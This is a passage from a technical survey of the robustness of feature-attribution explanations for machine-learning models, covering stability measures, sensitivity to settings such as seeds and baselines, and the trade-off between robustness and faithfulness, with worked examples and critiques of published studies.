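Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂, so its output for the input (1, 4) is 7. If we add 10 to each feature and subtract 40 from the model's output, the input becomes (11, 14) and the output is still 7. The gradient is (3, 1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (3, 4) to (33, 14), so the top feature changes from x₂ to x₁. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same results.

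Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite this work as showing that most saliency methods fail under simple transformations of the input and depend heavily on the reference point. These two findings are closely connected, because in the example Integrated Gradients returns (3, 4) again if the baseline moves to (10, 10) along with the data. Comparing an input with zero kelvin is different from comparing it with zero Celsius, so the two explanations should differ. The practical risk is that software uses zero by default and the user never learns which comparison it made.

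### Random seeds, sample counts and baselines

Many methods have settings that users choose by habit. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (*SAM*, 2020) tested how much these settings affect attributions when the model and the input stay the same. They used four classifiers and 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classified correctly. Two of the classifiers were standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were versions trained to resist adversarial noise, and their gradient-based explanations were generally more stable.

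For each photograph, they changed one setting at a time and compared the maps by SSIM, rank correlation and the correlation of edge directions:

- *LIME.* The map often changed when only the random seed did. The number of altered images it used also affected the map.
- *SmoothGrad.* They raised the number of noisy copies from 50 to as many as 800. The maps could look stable to the eye even though individual pixels still varied.
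- *Occlusion.* They varied the width of the square patch from 5 to 53 pixels, and this affected the maps more than the settings of SmoothGrad did.
- *Meaningful Perturbation.* This method searches for a small region whose blurring destroys the prediction. Its maps depended on the strength of the blur, the number of search steps and the random starting point.

A tennis ball on a black background shows why the patch width matters. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the region that occlusion highlighted grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the output. A user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object can't know which patch width to use.

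Even a tiny change can matter for some uses. When Bansal and colleagues changed a 53-pixel patch by one pixel, the maps stayed nearly identical by SSIM, but scores for how well each map located the main object varied by about 10% of their mean for the two standard networks. Across the settings they tested, this variation averaged about half of the mean for these networks.

Much of this variation does not appear in averages over a data set. Bansal and colleagues averaged the accuracy of LIME's maps over all the photographs for each value of a setting, then measured how much that average varied. On the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's score, changing the number of superpixels produced 130.5 times as much variation as changing the random seed.

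The seed can still matter for individual explanations. A new seed improves some maps and worsens others, so its effects largely cancel in the average. If the effects are independent across images, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of √1,735, or about 42. A change in the number of superpixels can shift all the maps in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove a shared shift. A rejected loan applicant receives only one explanation, so she is exposed to the full variation between seeds on a single input.

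Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should not depend on arbitrary settings. This is clearly right for seeds and sample counts. SmoothGrad uses a finite number of noise samples to estimate an average over all possible noise, so any difference between two seeds is error, and more samples reduce it. Going from 50 to 800 samples, for example, should cut the random error to a quarter, since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

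The argument for robustness is weaker for patch widths and baselines, because these settings help define what the explanation measures. Covering 5 pixels and covering 53 pixels are different interventions, and a model can respond differently to each. When it does, more computation will not make the resulting maps agree, and a method that forced them to agree would hide a real difference in the model's responses. The variation is still a problem if the user has no reason to prefer one patch width, but it can be addressed by reporting the setting or showing several maps.

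Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their own variant of Integrated Gradients. Baseline images with a single constant value gave results close to those from the usual black image, while results from other kinds of baseline differed more.

A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists six papers that test robustness to settings, all published between 2019 and 2021. Most directly compare the explanations produced under different settings, but Chen and colleagues compare scores such as fidelity. Graziani and colleagues change a setting step by step until the explanations stop changing, then choose a value from the stable range. This procedure suits sample counts, because explanations should converge as the number of samples grows. For a baseline, a stable range would only show that several choices produce the same explanation.

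### Testing the measures on known cases

A robustness measure can be wrong, but it can be checked by applying it to explainers whose robustness is already known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity this way in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*. Both measures should be near zero for a stable explainer and large for an unstable one.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a decision tree as their stable case. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. They trained it on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on textured backgrounds, to predict a number that depends on the shapes. The path through the tree shows which pixels the model checked, so it needs no separate explanation method. Each pixel's score reflects how much the questions about it helped to sort the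 training data. Both measures gave 0.000, as the researchers expected.

For the unstable case, they replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. They expected a value of 1, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They conclude that both measures are unreliable, since pure noise scored as almost perfectly stable.

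The result is surprising because it doesn't follow from the definitions. Two independent noise explanations with d scores are about √(2d) apart, which is 141 for 10,000 scores. If the evaluator first rescales them to length 1, as Yeh and colleagues do, they are about 1.41 apart. Neither figure is close to 0.01. The expected value of 1 has no clear basis either, because max-sensitivity can exceed 1.

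The formulas in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' paper limit the distance between inputs, not between predictions, although they suggest that the measures only include altered inputs whose predictions stay close to the original prediction. Filtering by prediction wouldn't help, because the remaining explanations would still be independent noise.

A more likely cause is the scale of the numbers. If the software divided each distance by the length of the input image, and the pixel values ran from 0 to 255 with a typical size of about 130, the result for pure noise with one score per pixel would be √2/130, or about 0.011. This is a guess, since the published formulas contain no such division, but it would also explain why the decision tree passed, because its distance of zero would still be zero after the division.

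The stable case also has a weakness, because an exact explanation isn't necessarily robust. If a tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 100 and the pixel's value is 99.99, a little noise can send the image down another branch, and a correct explanation then has to change. The perfect result shows that the noise didn't change the explanations, perhaps because it was too small to cross any threshold. The study is therefore a good reason to run pure noise through any implementation before trusting its results, but weak evidence against the measures as defined.

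Pure noise is also the easiest kind of instability to find by random sampling, because it shows up at every sampled point. Sampling is more likely to miss instability when an explanation is stable almost everywhere but jumps in a small region. In the ReLU example, let x₂ be 0.901. Only noise above 0.099 crosses the kink, which happens in 0.5% of draws. An evaluator who samples 50 random points misses the jump 78% of the time and reports a max-sensitivity of 0 instead of 2.

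The gap between random noise and a deliberate search is much larger for images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose the explanation jumps only if the image moves far enough in one particular direction, with half of the values rising and the other half falling by the same amount. A search can change every value by the full 0.1, up or down as needed, and so move the image about 39 in that direction. Random noise typically moves it only about 0.06 in that direction, because the changes to individual values mostly cancel out. A maximum over 50 random points is therefore only a lower bound on max-sensitivity, and it may be far too low. A search also gives a lower bound, but usually one closer to the true value.

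### Current practice

Papers still use the measures from 2018 and 2019. Myana and colleagues, for example, use max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. They also use *relative input stability*, which divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input. They estimate all three on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 50 random points per photograph and r = 0.1.

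Their paper introduces ERIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients. At each step from the baseline to the input, ERIG divides the change in the model's output among the features, giving more to those with larger squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how even the division is. The table gives results for ResNet101, and lower values are better. Guided IG and Blur IG change the path from the baseline to the input, and IDGI divides the output change in proportion to the squared gradients.

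| Method | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.1391 | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| Blur IG | 0.1750 | 0.0078 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 0.3723 | 0.0166 | 88.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6872 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |

The middle column adds almost nothing to the one before it, because in so many dimensions random points all lie at nearly the same distance from the input. For a 224 × 224 colour image and r = 0.1, that distance is about 22.4, and dividing 0.6872 by 22.4 gives 0.0307. The two measures rank the six methods in the same order on all six networks in the main experiment. They could disagree only if the evaluator searched at different distances, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did.

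Relative input stability ranks the methods differently. SmoothGrad is third by max-sensitivity but last by the relative measure. ERIG is best on both, but its lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from a factor of about 8,000 to 28. This is probably because max-sensitivity, as Myana and colleagues define it, doesn't rescale the explanations. ERIG's weights are positive and sum to 1, so a change of 1 in the output, spread evenly over 150,528 values, gives an explanation with a length of only 0.0026, which can't change much in absolute terms. In Integrated Gradients, large positive and negative scores can cancel in the total, so the explanation can be much longer. The factor of 28 is the fairer comparison and still a substantial improvement.

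Myana and colleagues report that ERIG keeps its advantage when they choose the changes to the input adversarially. This added test is useful because the 50 random points would probably miss the kind of change that Ghorbani and colleagues looked for.

They also point out that these measures require a lot of computation. A path method with 200 steps needs a million forward and backward passes for 100 images and 50 points per image. To reduce this, they propose estimating how noisy a single map is instead. One of their two estimators slides over the map a small filter that responds to abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and reports the negative logarithm of the resulting variance, so a higher score means less noise. In their experiments, methods with less noisy maps also tended to be more stable.

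However, the substitute never compares two explanations, so it would miss a smooth highlight that jumped from one side of the image to the other. A constant map has no noise and would get an infinitely good score. The estimator also depends on scale, since dividing every score in a map by 10 raises the result by 2. It may be useful for screening many versions of one method, but a claim about robustness still needs explanations of at least two inputs.

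## Unstable methods and unstable models

If adding slight noise to an input changes its explanation, the method may be unstable, or the model may behave differently at the two inputs. The usual argument for robustness rules out the second possibility by assuming that the model treats close inputs alike. If it does, and a good explanation shows how the model treats an input, then close inputs should have close explanations.

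Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add the condition that the change to the input should barely alter the prediction. The reasons for an output can still change while the output stays the same, as the max(x₁, x₂) example showed. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same objection with a decision tree whose branches may use entirely different features. But the model isn't always the cause of an unstable explanation. Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation can also change faster than the model does.

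### What "treating alike" means

The function f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(1000x₁) has a faster ripple than the earlier sine example. Moving x₁ from 0 to π/1000, a step of about 0.003, raises the output by only 0.009, but the derivative with respect to x₁, 3 + 10·cos(1000x₁), falls from 13 to −7. Both values are correct, since increasing x₁ by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0013 at the first point and lowers it by 0.0007 at the second.

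The model gives almost the same output for these two inputs, but their gradients need not be close, because a gradient measures slope rather than output. Similar outputs are a better reason to expect similar explanations from methods that measure each feature's contribution to the output. With x₂ = 2 and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2) at the first point and (0.009, 2) at the second, so its attributions change about as little as the output does.

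If we judge the model by its gradients, it treats the inputs very differently, so the gradient method's scores should change between them. The gradient method can never fail this standard, which is a drawback. The standard can still detect a method that adds noise to the gradient, since that method's scores would change even where the gradient is constant. But it wrongly penalizes gradient times input, whose scores should change with the input's value even when the gradient stays the same.

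Comparing internal computations has another problem, because different networks can compute the same function in different ways. One network might pass x₁ to the output, while another computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). Both output x₁, with a slope of 1 on either side of zero, but in the second network the inputs −0.01 and 0.01 activate different units. Under this standard, a method would be excused for changing its explanation at zero in the second network but not in the first, which conflicts with implementation invariance.

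None of these standards suits every method. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation should show before deciding which inputs the model treats alike.

### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the local Lipschitz estimate implicitly assumes the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does. Their three scores all start from the proportional change in the explanation, which divides each feature's change by its original score and takes the length of the resulting vector. They differ in the divisor:

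- *Relative input stability*, which Myana and colleagues also used, divides by the proportional change in the input.
- *Relative representation stability* divides by the proportional change in the values of a hidden layer.
- *Relative output stability* divides by the distance between the model's logits, the class scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

Each score is the maximum over noisy copies of x that the model assigns to the same class, and higher values mean less stability.

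The earlier function x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) shows how much the choice of divisor affects the score. Suppose the hidden layer holds x₁ and x₂ − 1, and the input moves from (1, 1.001) to (1, 0.999). The gradient goes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), so the gradient for x₂ changes by 100%. The value of x₂ changes by only 0.2% and the output by 0.002, so the input and output scores are both about 500. But the hidden value goes from 0.001 to −0.001, a change of 200%, so the representation score is 0.5. Only the representation score accounts for the jump happening inside the model. In the sine example, the output score for the gradient is about 163, even though the gradient is exactly right. The input score is undefined there because x₁ starts at 0.

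Agarwal and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the input score from the representation score and the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layer. None of their experiments violated it, but the bound can fail because the proof divides by the length of a whole vector, while the definitions divide feature by feature. In the ReLU example, the hidden layer's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound would be below 1, although the input score is 500.

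They compared the explanation methods on three data sets about credit, bail and income, using 100 records and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output scores, by an average of 12.7%. This result doesn't show that the scores isolate the method's share of the instability. For any pair of inputs, each score's divisor is the same for every explanation method, so if one method looks twice as stable as another by one score, it looks twice as stable by all three. The divisors can affect a comparison of methods only by changing which noisy copies give the maximum and how much each input counts in the summary. The divisors matter more when comparing one method across several models.

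The three scores are still in use. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) includes them in its account of existing stability metrics.

### Neighbours with similar outputs

Another approach uses the model's output to choose the neighbouring inputs. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) call an input y similar to x if the two are within a distance ρ and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between the explanation of x and those of similar inputs, so lower is better. Yin and colleagues' synonym test similarly limits the change in output.

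Random noise is a poor source of neighbours for this purpose. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. They therefore generate neighbours with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They train a separate GAN for each image they want to explain, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the real examples. They add penalties meant to keep the predicted class the same and the logit within δ.

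Kiourti and colleagues trained two models on each of three image data sets, one properly and the other for only one or two passes through the data. The accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two models. On CIFAR-10, for example, Integrated Gradients ranked last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models, which Kiourti and colleagues see as a sign that it measures the method and not the quality of the model.

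A stable ranking is weak evidence for that, because the constant explainer would come first on every model. OSR as defined also uses raw distances, so a method whose scores are always small will tend to rank well whatever the model. Equal outputs don't guarantee equal behaviour either. The two points in the sine example count as similar, so OSR would count a change of 20 against the gradient, even though that change comes entirely from the model.

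The neighbours are also questionable. The experiments use a δ of 5, which is a loose limit. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148 and can lower its probability from 99.9% to 87%. The training penalty, as printed, also does the opposite of what the definition requires. It is zero when the new image's logit is at least δ below the original's, and positive when the two are closer. This may be a misprint, since the reported logits do stay within δ.

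### Limits with a factor for the model and a factor for the method

Removal-based methods, such as occlusion, LIME and Shapley-value methods, query the model with some features missing and combine the outputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far these attributions can move. For a change in the input, the limit is

‖Φ(f, x) − Φ(f, y)‖ ≤ L · 2√d · ‖x − y‖,

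where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. The factor 2√d comes from the method and holds for occlusion and Shapley values.

If the method replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, the model's output still changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each Shapley score is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2L‖x − y‖. With d scores, the whole attribution changes by at most 2L√d‖x − y‖.

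In the sine example, L is about 13, which gives a limit of 0.12. Shapley values with a zero baseline move by 0.009, while the gradient moves by 20. The limit does not apply to the gradient because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the gradient's robustness depends on the model's curvature, which the ripple makes very large.

SmoothGrad's user controls part of the limit by choosing the standard deviation of the added noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a Lipschitz constant that grows with the model's largest gradient and shrinks as this standard deviation increases. In the sine example, SmoothGrad's score for x₁ goes from 9.1 at one point to −3.1 at the other when the standard deviation is 0.001, but is 3 at both points when it is 0.01.

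The limit for a change in the model has the same form:

‖Φ(f, x) − Φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · (largest difference between the outputs of f and f′)

Lin and colleagues present this as a robustness guarantee that applies, for example, when someone compresses a model with little effect on its outputs. It also limits sensitivity. If f′ is the sine example without its ripple, the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so their Shapley values differ by at most 0.03. But their gradients at x₁ = 0 differ by 10, so an auditor looking for the ripple would need the gradient.

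The ceiling on how far two models' explanations can differ also depends on how the method fills in missing features. With conditional removal, which draws them from values that usually accompany the known ones, the ceiling depends only on how much the two models differ on realistic data. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data in which the first two features were always equal. The models' Shapley values were nearly identical with conditional removal but could differ a lot with fixed baselines.

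Conditional removal is less robust to changes in the input, because changing a known feature also changes the likely values of the missing ones. L becomes L + 2BM in the limit, where B is the largest possible output and M is the rate at which the distribution of missing features can change. For the first regression, L is about 1.5. If the correlation between the first two features is 0.9 instead of 1, the formula for Gaussian data gives 2BM ≈ 3.1, which triples the limit.

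These limits use the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so they are often far too loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. At a correlation of 1, the limit for conditional removal is infinite, although the measured changes were modest. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead relates an explainer's robustness to the probability that the model is locally smooth.

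Experiments support the idea that some of the instability comes from the model. Lin and colleagues trained networks with varying amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages a smaller L. On wine data and three image data sets, more weight decay made removal-based attributions more stable under noise. Accuracy stayed about the same on all but one of the image data sets, where heavy weight decay reduced it. The explanation methods were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the models.

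### Does stability belong to the model or to the pair?

A model can also change through further training. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, want explanations to stay similar when an update barely affects the predictions. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance the explanation moves under a chosen kind of small change. Mutual information, which measures the statistical dependence between two variables, is among the best-scoring measures on their benchmark. But Sengupta and colleagues say that it doesn't explain individual predictions, and a measure that ignores the individual input can't be affected by noise in that input.

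Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody can call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They compare omitting the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. Their position paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports an experiment on chest X-rays with five diagnostic classes.

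They took three image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final classification layer for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then the whole network for ten more. They compared the explanation maps from epochs 8 and 19 for 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both points. The maps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM that weight the activations differently. The main measure was overlap. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked the pixels above 0.2, and divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in either.

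| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its overlap hardly depends on the method. They also want papers on explanation stability to test at least two methods, and they want medical regulators to require manufacturers to specify the method they use.

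The experiment's basic problem is that training the whole network changes the model. It therefore measures sensitivity, as defined here, and a low overlap may be correct. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two epochs, so its high overlap under LayerCAM could mean that LayerCAM failed to reflect a real change. Elangovan and Ting kept only correctly classified images to exclude the effects of corrected errors. But like the models in a Rashomon set, the two versions of a network can give the same correct answer for different reasons.

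The reversal is also smaller than it appears in the paper. ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, and only the top two networks swap places. Tuberculosis has 53% of the weight in the averages but accounts for only 4% of the test images. If all five classes count equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.032, though DenseNet201 still leads under Grad-CAM++. In the paper's own significance test, the LayerCAM difference is 0.019, with an effect classed as negligible.

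A bigger concern is that the ranking depends on the similarity measure. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, and InceptionV3 under LayerCAM has the lowest correlation in the table despite having the highest overlap. Large marked areas could explain this mismatch, because two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67.

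Elangovan and Ting anticipate the objection that we should expect different methods to disagree because they measure different things. They reply that this is a reason to test several methods, since a result for one can't establish stability in general. That reply is sound and doesn't depend on the X-ray results. But two closely related methods are a narrow basis for conclusions about network architectures, and Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that other families of methods need testing.

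The claim that stability depends on the pair of model and method is well supported by other evidence. Lin and colleagues' limit multiplies a factor from the model by one from the method, and Guided Backpropagation behaved differently on detectors with and without ReLUs. But the words "not the model" go too far. Some models seem easier to explain stably than others, since weight decay stabilised several removal-based methods at once. A more direct test of the thesis would keep the weights fixed, add noise to the X-rays and include at least one removal-based method.

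## The trade-off between robustness and faithfulness

The constant explainer is perfectly robust but provides no information about the model. Making explanations more robust could therefore make them less faithful. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own max-sensitivity measure, but they argue that moderate smoothing can improve both properties. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that smoothing can also make explanations less faithful. The two results are compatible because each depends on what the explanation has to be faithful to.

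### Infidelity

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues propose, scores an attribution by how well it predicts the effect of changing the input. The evaluator subtracts a random vector I from x and computes

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I·Φ(f, x) multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results to give the predicted fall in the output. The second term is the actual fall, E is the average over I, and lower values are better.

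Take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), and let the perturbation I remove x₁, x₂ or both with equal probability. The output falls by 1 every time. Occlusion's scores of 1 and 1 predict falls of 1, 1 and 2, so their infidelity is 1/3. Integrated Gradients' scores of ½ and ½ predict falls of ½, ½ and 1, so their infidelity is 1/6. The best possible scores are ⅔ and ⅔, with an infidelity of 1/9. In general, the best attribution is the least-squares fit of the output changes to the input changes.

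Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the choice of perturbation I. If I changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If I sets one feature to zero, occlusion has the lowest infidelity once its scores are divided by the feature values. So an infidelity score means little unless the evaluator also reports the distribution of I.

### When smoothing is guaranteed to help

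Smoothing replaces the explanation of x with a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs z. SmoothGrad is the case where the explanation is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian.

The first theorem shows that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the points z. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Moving x moves every z by the same amount, so the change in the smoothed explanation is the average of the changes in the original explanation at those points. The length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths.

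The second theorem concerns faithfulness:

INFD(Φₖ, f, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · (average of INFD(Φ, f, z) over the neighbours z),

where Φₖ is the smoothed explanation. Both constants describe what happens when we use a neighbour's explanation to predict how the output at x responds to I:

- C₁ is the average squared difference between the model's responses at z and at x, divided by the average squared error of these borrowed predictions. It is small if the explanation varies much more than the model's response does.
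- C₂ is the square of the average error, divided by the average squared error. It is 1 if all the neighbours make the same error and close to 0 if their errors cancel.

The proof has two steps. The explanation for a neighbour z describes the model's response at z, so using it at x adds some error, which C₁ limits. Averaging the neighbours' explanations then lets their errors cancel, and C₂ measures how much they cancel.

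Smoothing lowers infidelity if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁ and the neighbours' average infidelity is close to the infidelity at x, which Yeh and colleagues say is usual. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.6. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but that range is too wide because 1 − 2√C₁ is positive only when C₁ is below ¼. Applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square errors instead gives the factor C₂ / (1 − √C₁)², which works for any C₁ below 1.

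### Smoothing the ripple

In the example f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(1000x₁), the gradient's score for x₁ is 3 + 10·cos(1000x₁), which swings between 13 and −7. Averaging a wave cos(ωx) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by e^(−ω²σ²/2). With ω = 1000 and σ = 0.003, this factor is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. It shrinks the swing from ±10 to about ±0.11, so the smoothed score stays between about 2.89 and 3.11.

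At x₁ = 0, the gradient score is 13 and the smoothed score is 3.11. The table shows how well each score predicts the fall in the output when x₁ decreases.

| Decrease in x₁ | Actual fall in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00130 | 0.00130 | 0.00031 |
| 0.1 | 0.295 | 1.3 | 0.311 |

The smoothed score is accurate for the neighbourhood but not for the point itself. For the decrease of 0.1, smoothing cuts the infidelity from 1.01 to 0.0003, and the theorem easily applies because C₁ is about 0.0001 and C₂ about 0.0005. For the decrease of 0.0001, C₁ is almost exactly 1, so even the repaired theorem gives no useful guarantee, and smoothing makes the prediction worse.

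Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on whether the user wants to explain the point or its surroundings. A loan applicant who wants to know what a $5,000 raise would do needs the smoothed answer, while an engineer checking the model for ripples needs the gradient. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbations among the choices every attribution study should report, because it determines which neighbourhood counts as local.

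These figures assume exact averaging. With 200 noise samples, the random error in SmoothGrad's score would be about 0.5, which is larger than the remaining swing.

### Smoothing real networks

Yeh and colleagues smoothed several explanations by averaging them over 200 random points, with each pixel changed by up to 0.2. They multiplied every attribution in the table by the input and measured infidelity by removing random squares from the image. Before computing infidelity, they rescaled each explanation by the factor that gave it the lowest infidelity, so only the proportions between scores affected the result. The arrows show the change from the original explanation to the smoothed one. "Square" is the explanation that minimises this version of infidelity.

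| Method | MNIST, max-sensitivity | MNIST, infidelity | CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity | CIFAR-10, infidelity | ImageNet, max-sensitivity | ImageNet, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
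| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing never worsened either measure, but the paper's claim that it improved both in every case is slightly too strong. The gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet didn't change. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity and left infidelity almost unchanged, which suggests that greater robustness didn't reduce faithfulness there, but not that it increased it much. The largest gain was for plain gradients on MNIST, which were not multiplied by the input and were tested with a different perturbation. Their max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

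More smoothing isn't always better. When the radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The best radius isn't known in advance. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that users set SmoothGrad's noise level by hand or by a rule of thumb. In the ripple example, a standard deviation of 0.0003 instead of 0.003 would leave a swing of ±9.6.

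The table also shows signs of a trade-off. Square has by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, but also the highest max-sensitivity. Guided Backpropagation has lower infidelity than the gradient on ImageNet, although it barely responds to the model's upper layers, so low infidelity doesn't guarantee sensitivity to the model.

A small user study tested whether lower infidelity helps people. Sixteen participants saw a picture of a bird or a frog next to a caption, together with an explanation, and judged whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. Smoothing the gradient reduced its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised participants' accuracy only from 47% to 50%, which is chance. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, accuracy reached 88%. That explanation had an advantage because its version of infidelity was measured by removing the picture or the caption, the same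 two options participants had to choose between.

### When smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. However, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

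Much of the difference from the earlier result comes from how *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness. According to the paper, when the perturbations are Gaussian and the similarity measure is Euclidean distance, this definition amounts to *gradient matching*, which penalises the squared distance between an explanation and the gradient at the same point. The gradient has a penalty of zero, so smoothing can only increase it. At x₁ = 0 in the ripple example, the smoothed gradient's penalty is (13 − 3.11)², or about 98, even though the smoothed gradient predicts the effect of larger changes far better than the gradient does.

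Averaging the gradient over noise gives the same result as averaging the model's output over noise and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore exactly explains a different model, one whose ripple is 90 times smaller. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to smoothing in general. It treats methods such as Grad-CAM as explaining a smoother surrogate of the network, and defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap". How much the gap matters depends on whether the detail removed by smoothing affects anything the user cares about.

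The trade-off also depends on the measure in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which introduces MeTFA, a method that smooths explanations with repeated sampling and a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some explanation methods but clearly raised "robust" versions of those scores. The paper suggests that the original explanations had overfitted to artefacts and features that don't survive noise. That may be true, but a model can depend on such features, and an explanation that omits them is then incomplete.

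Smoothing doesn't guarantee robustness against every kind of change. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed explanations were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. The smoothed explanations mainly resisted attacks that add small numbers to the pixels, but a combination of additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them.

### Choosing the balance

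Instead of hoping that a noise level gives the right balance, Tadesse and colleagues let the user set it. Their method, POE, chooses the explanations Eₙ of a set of inputs xₙ to minimise

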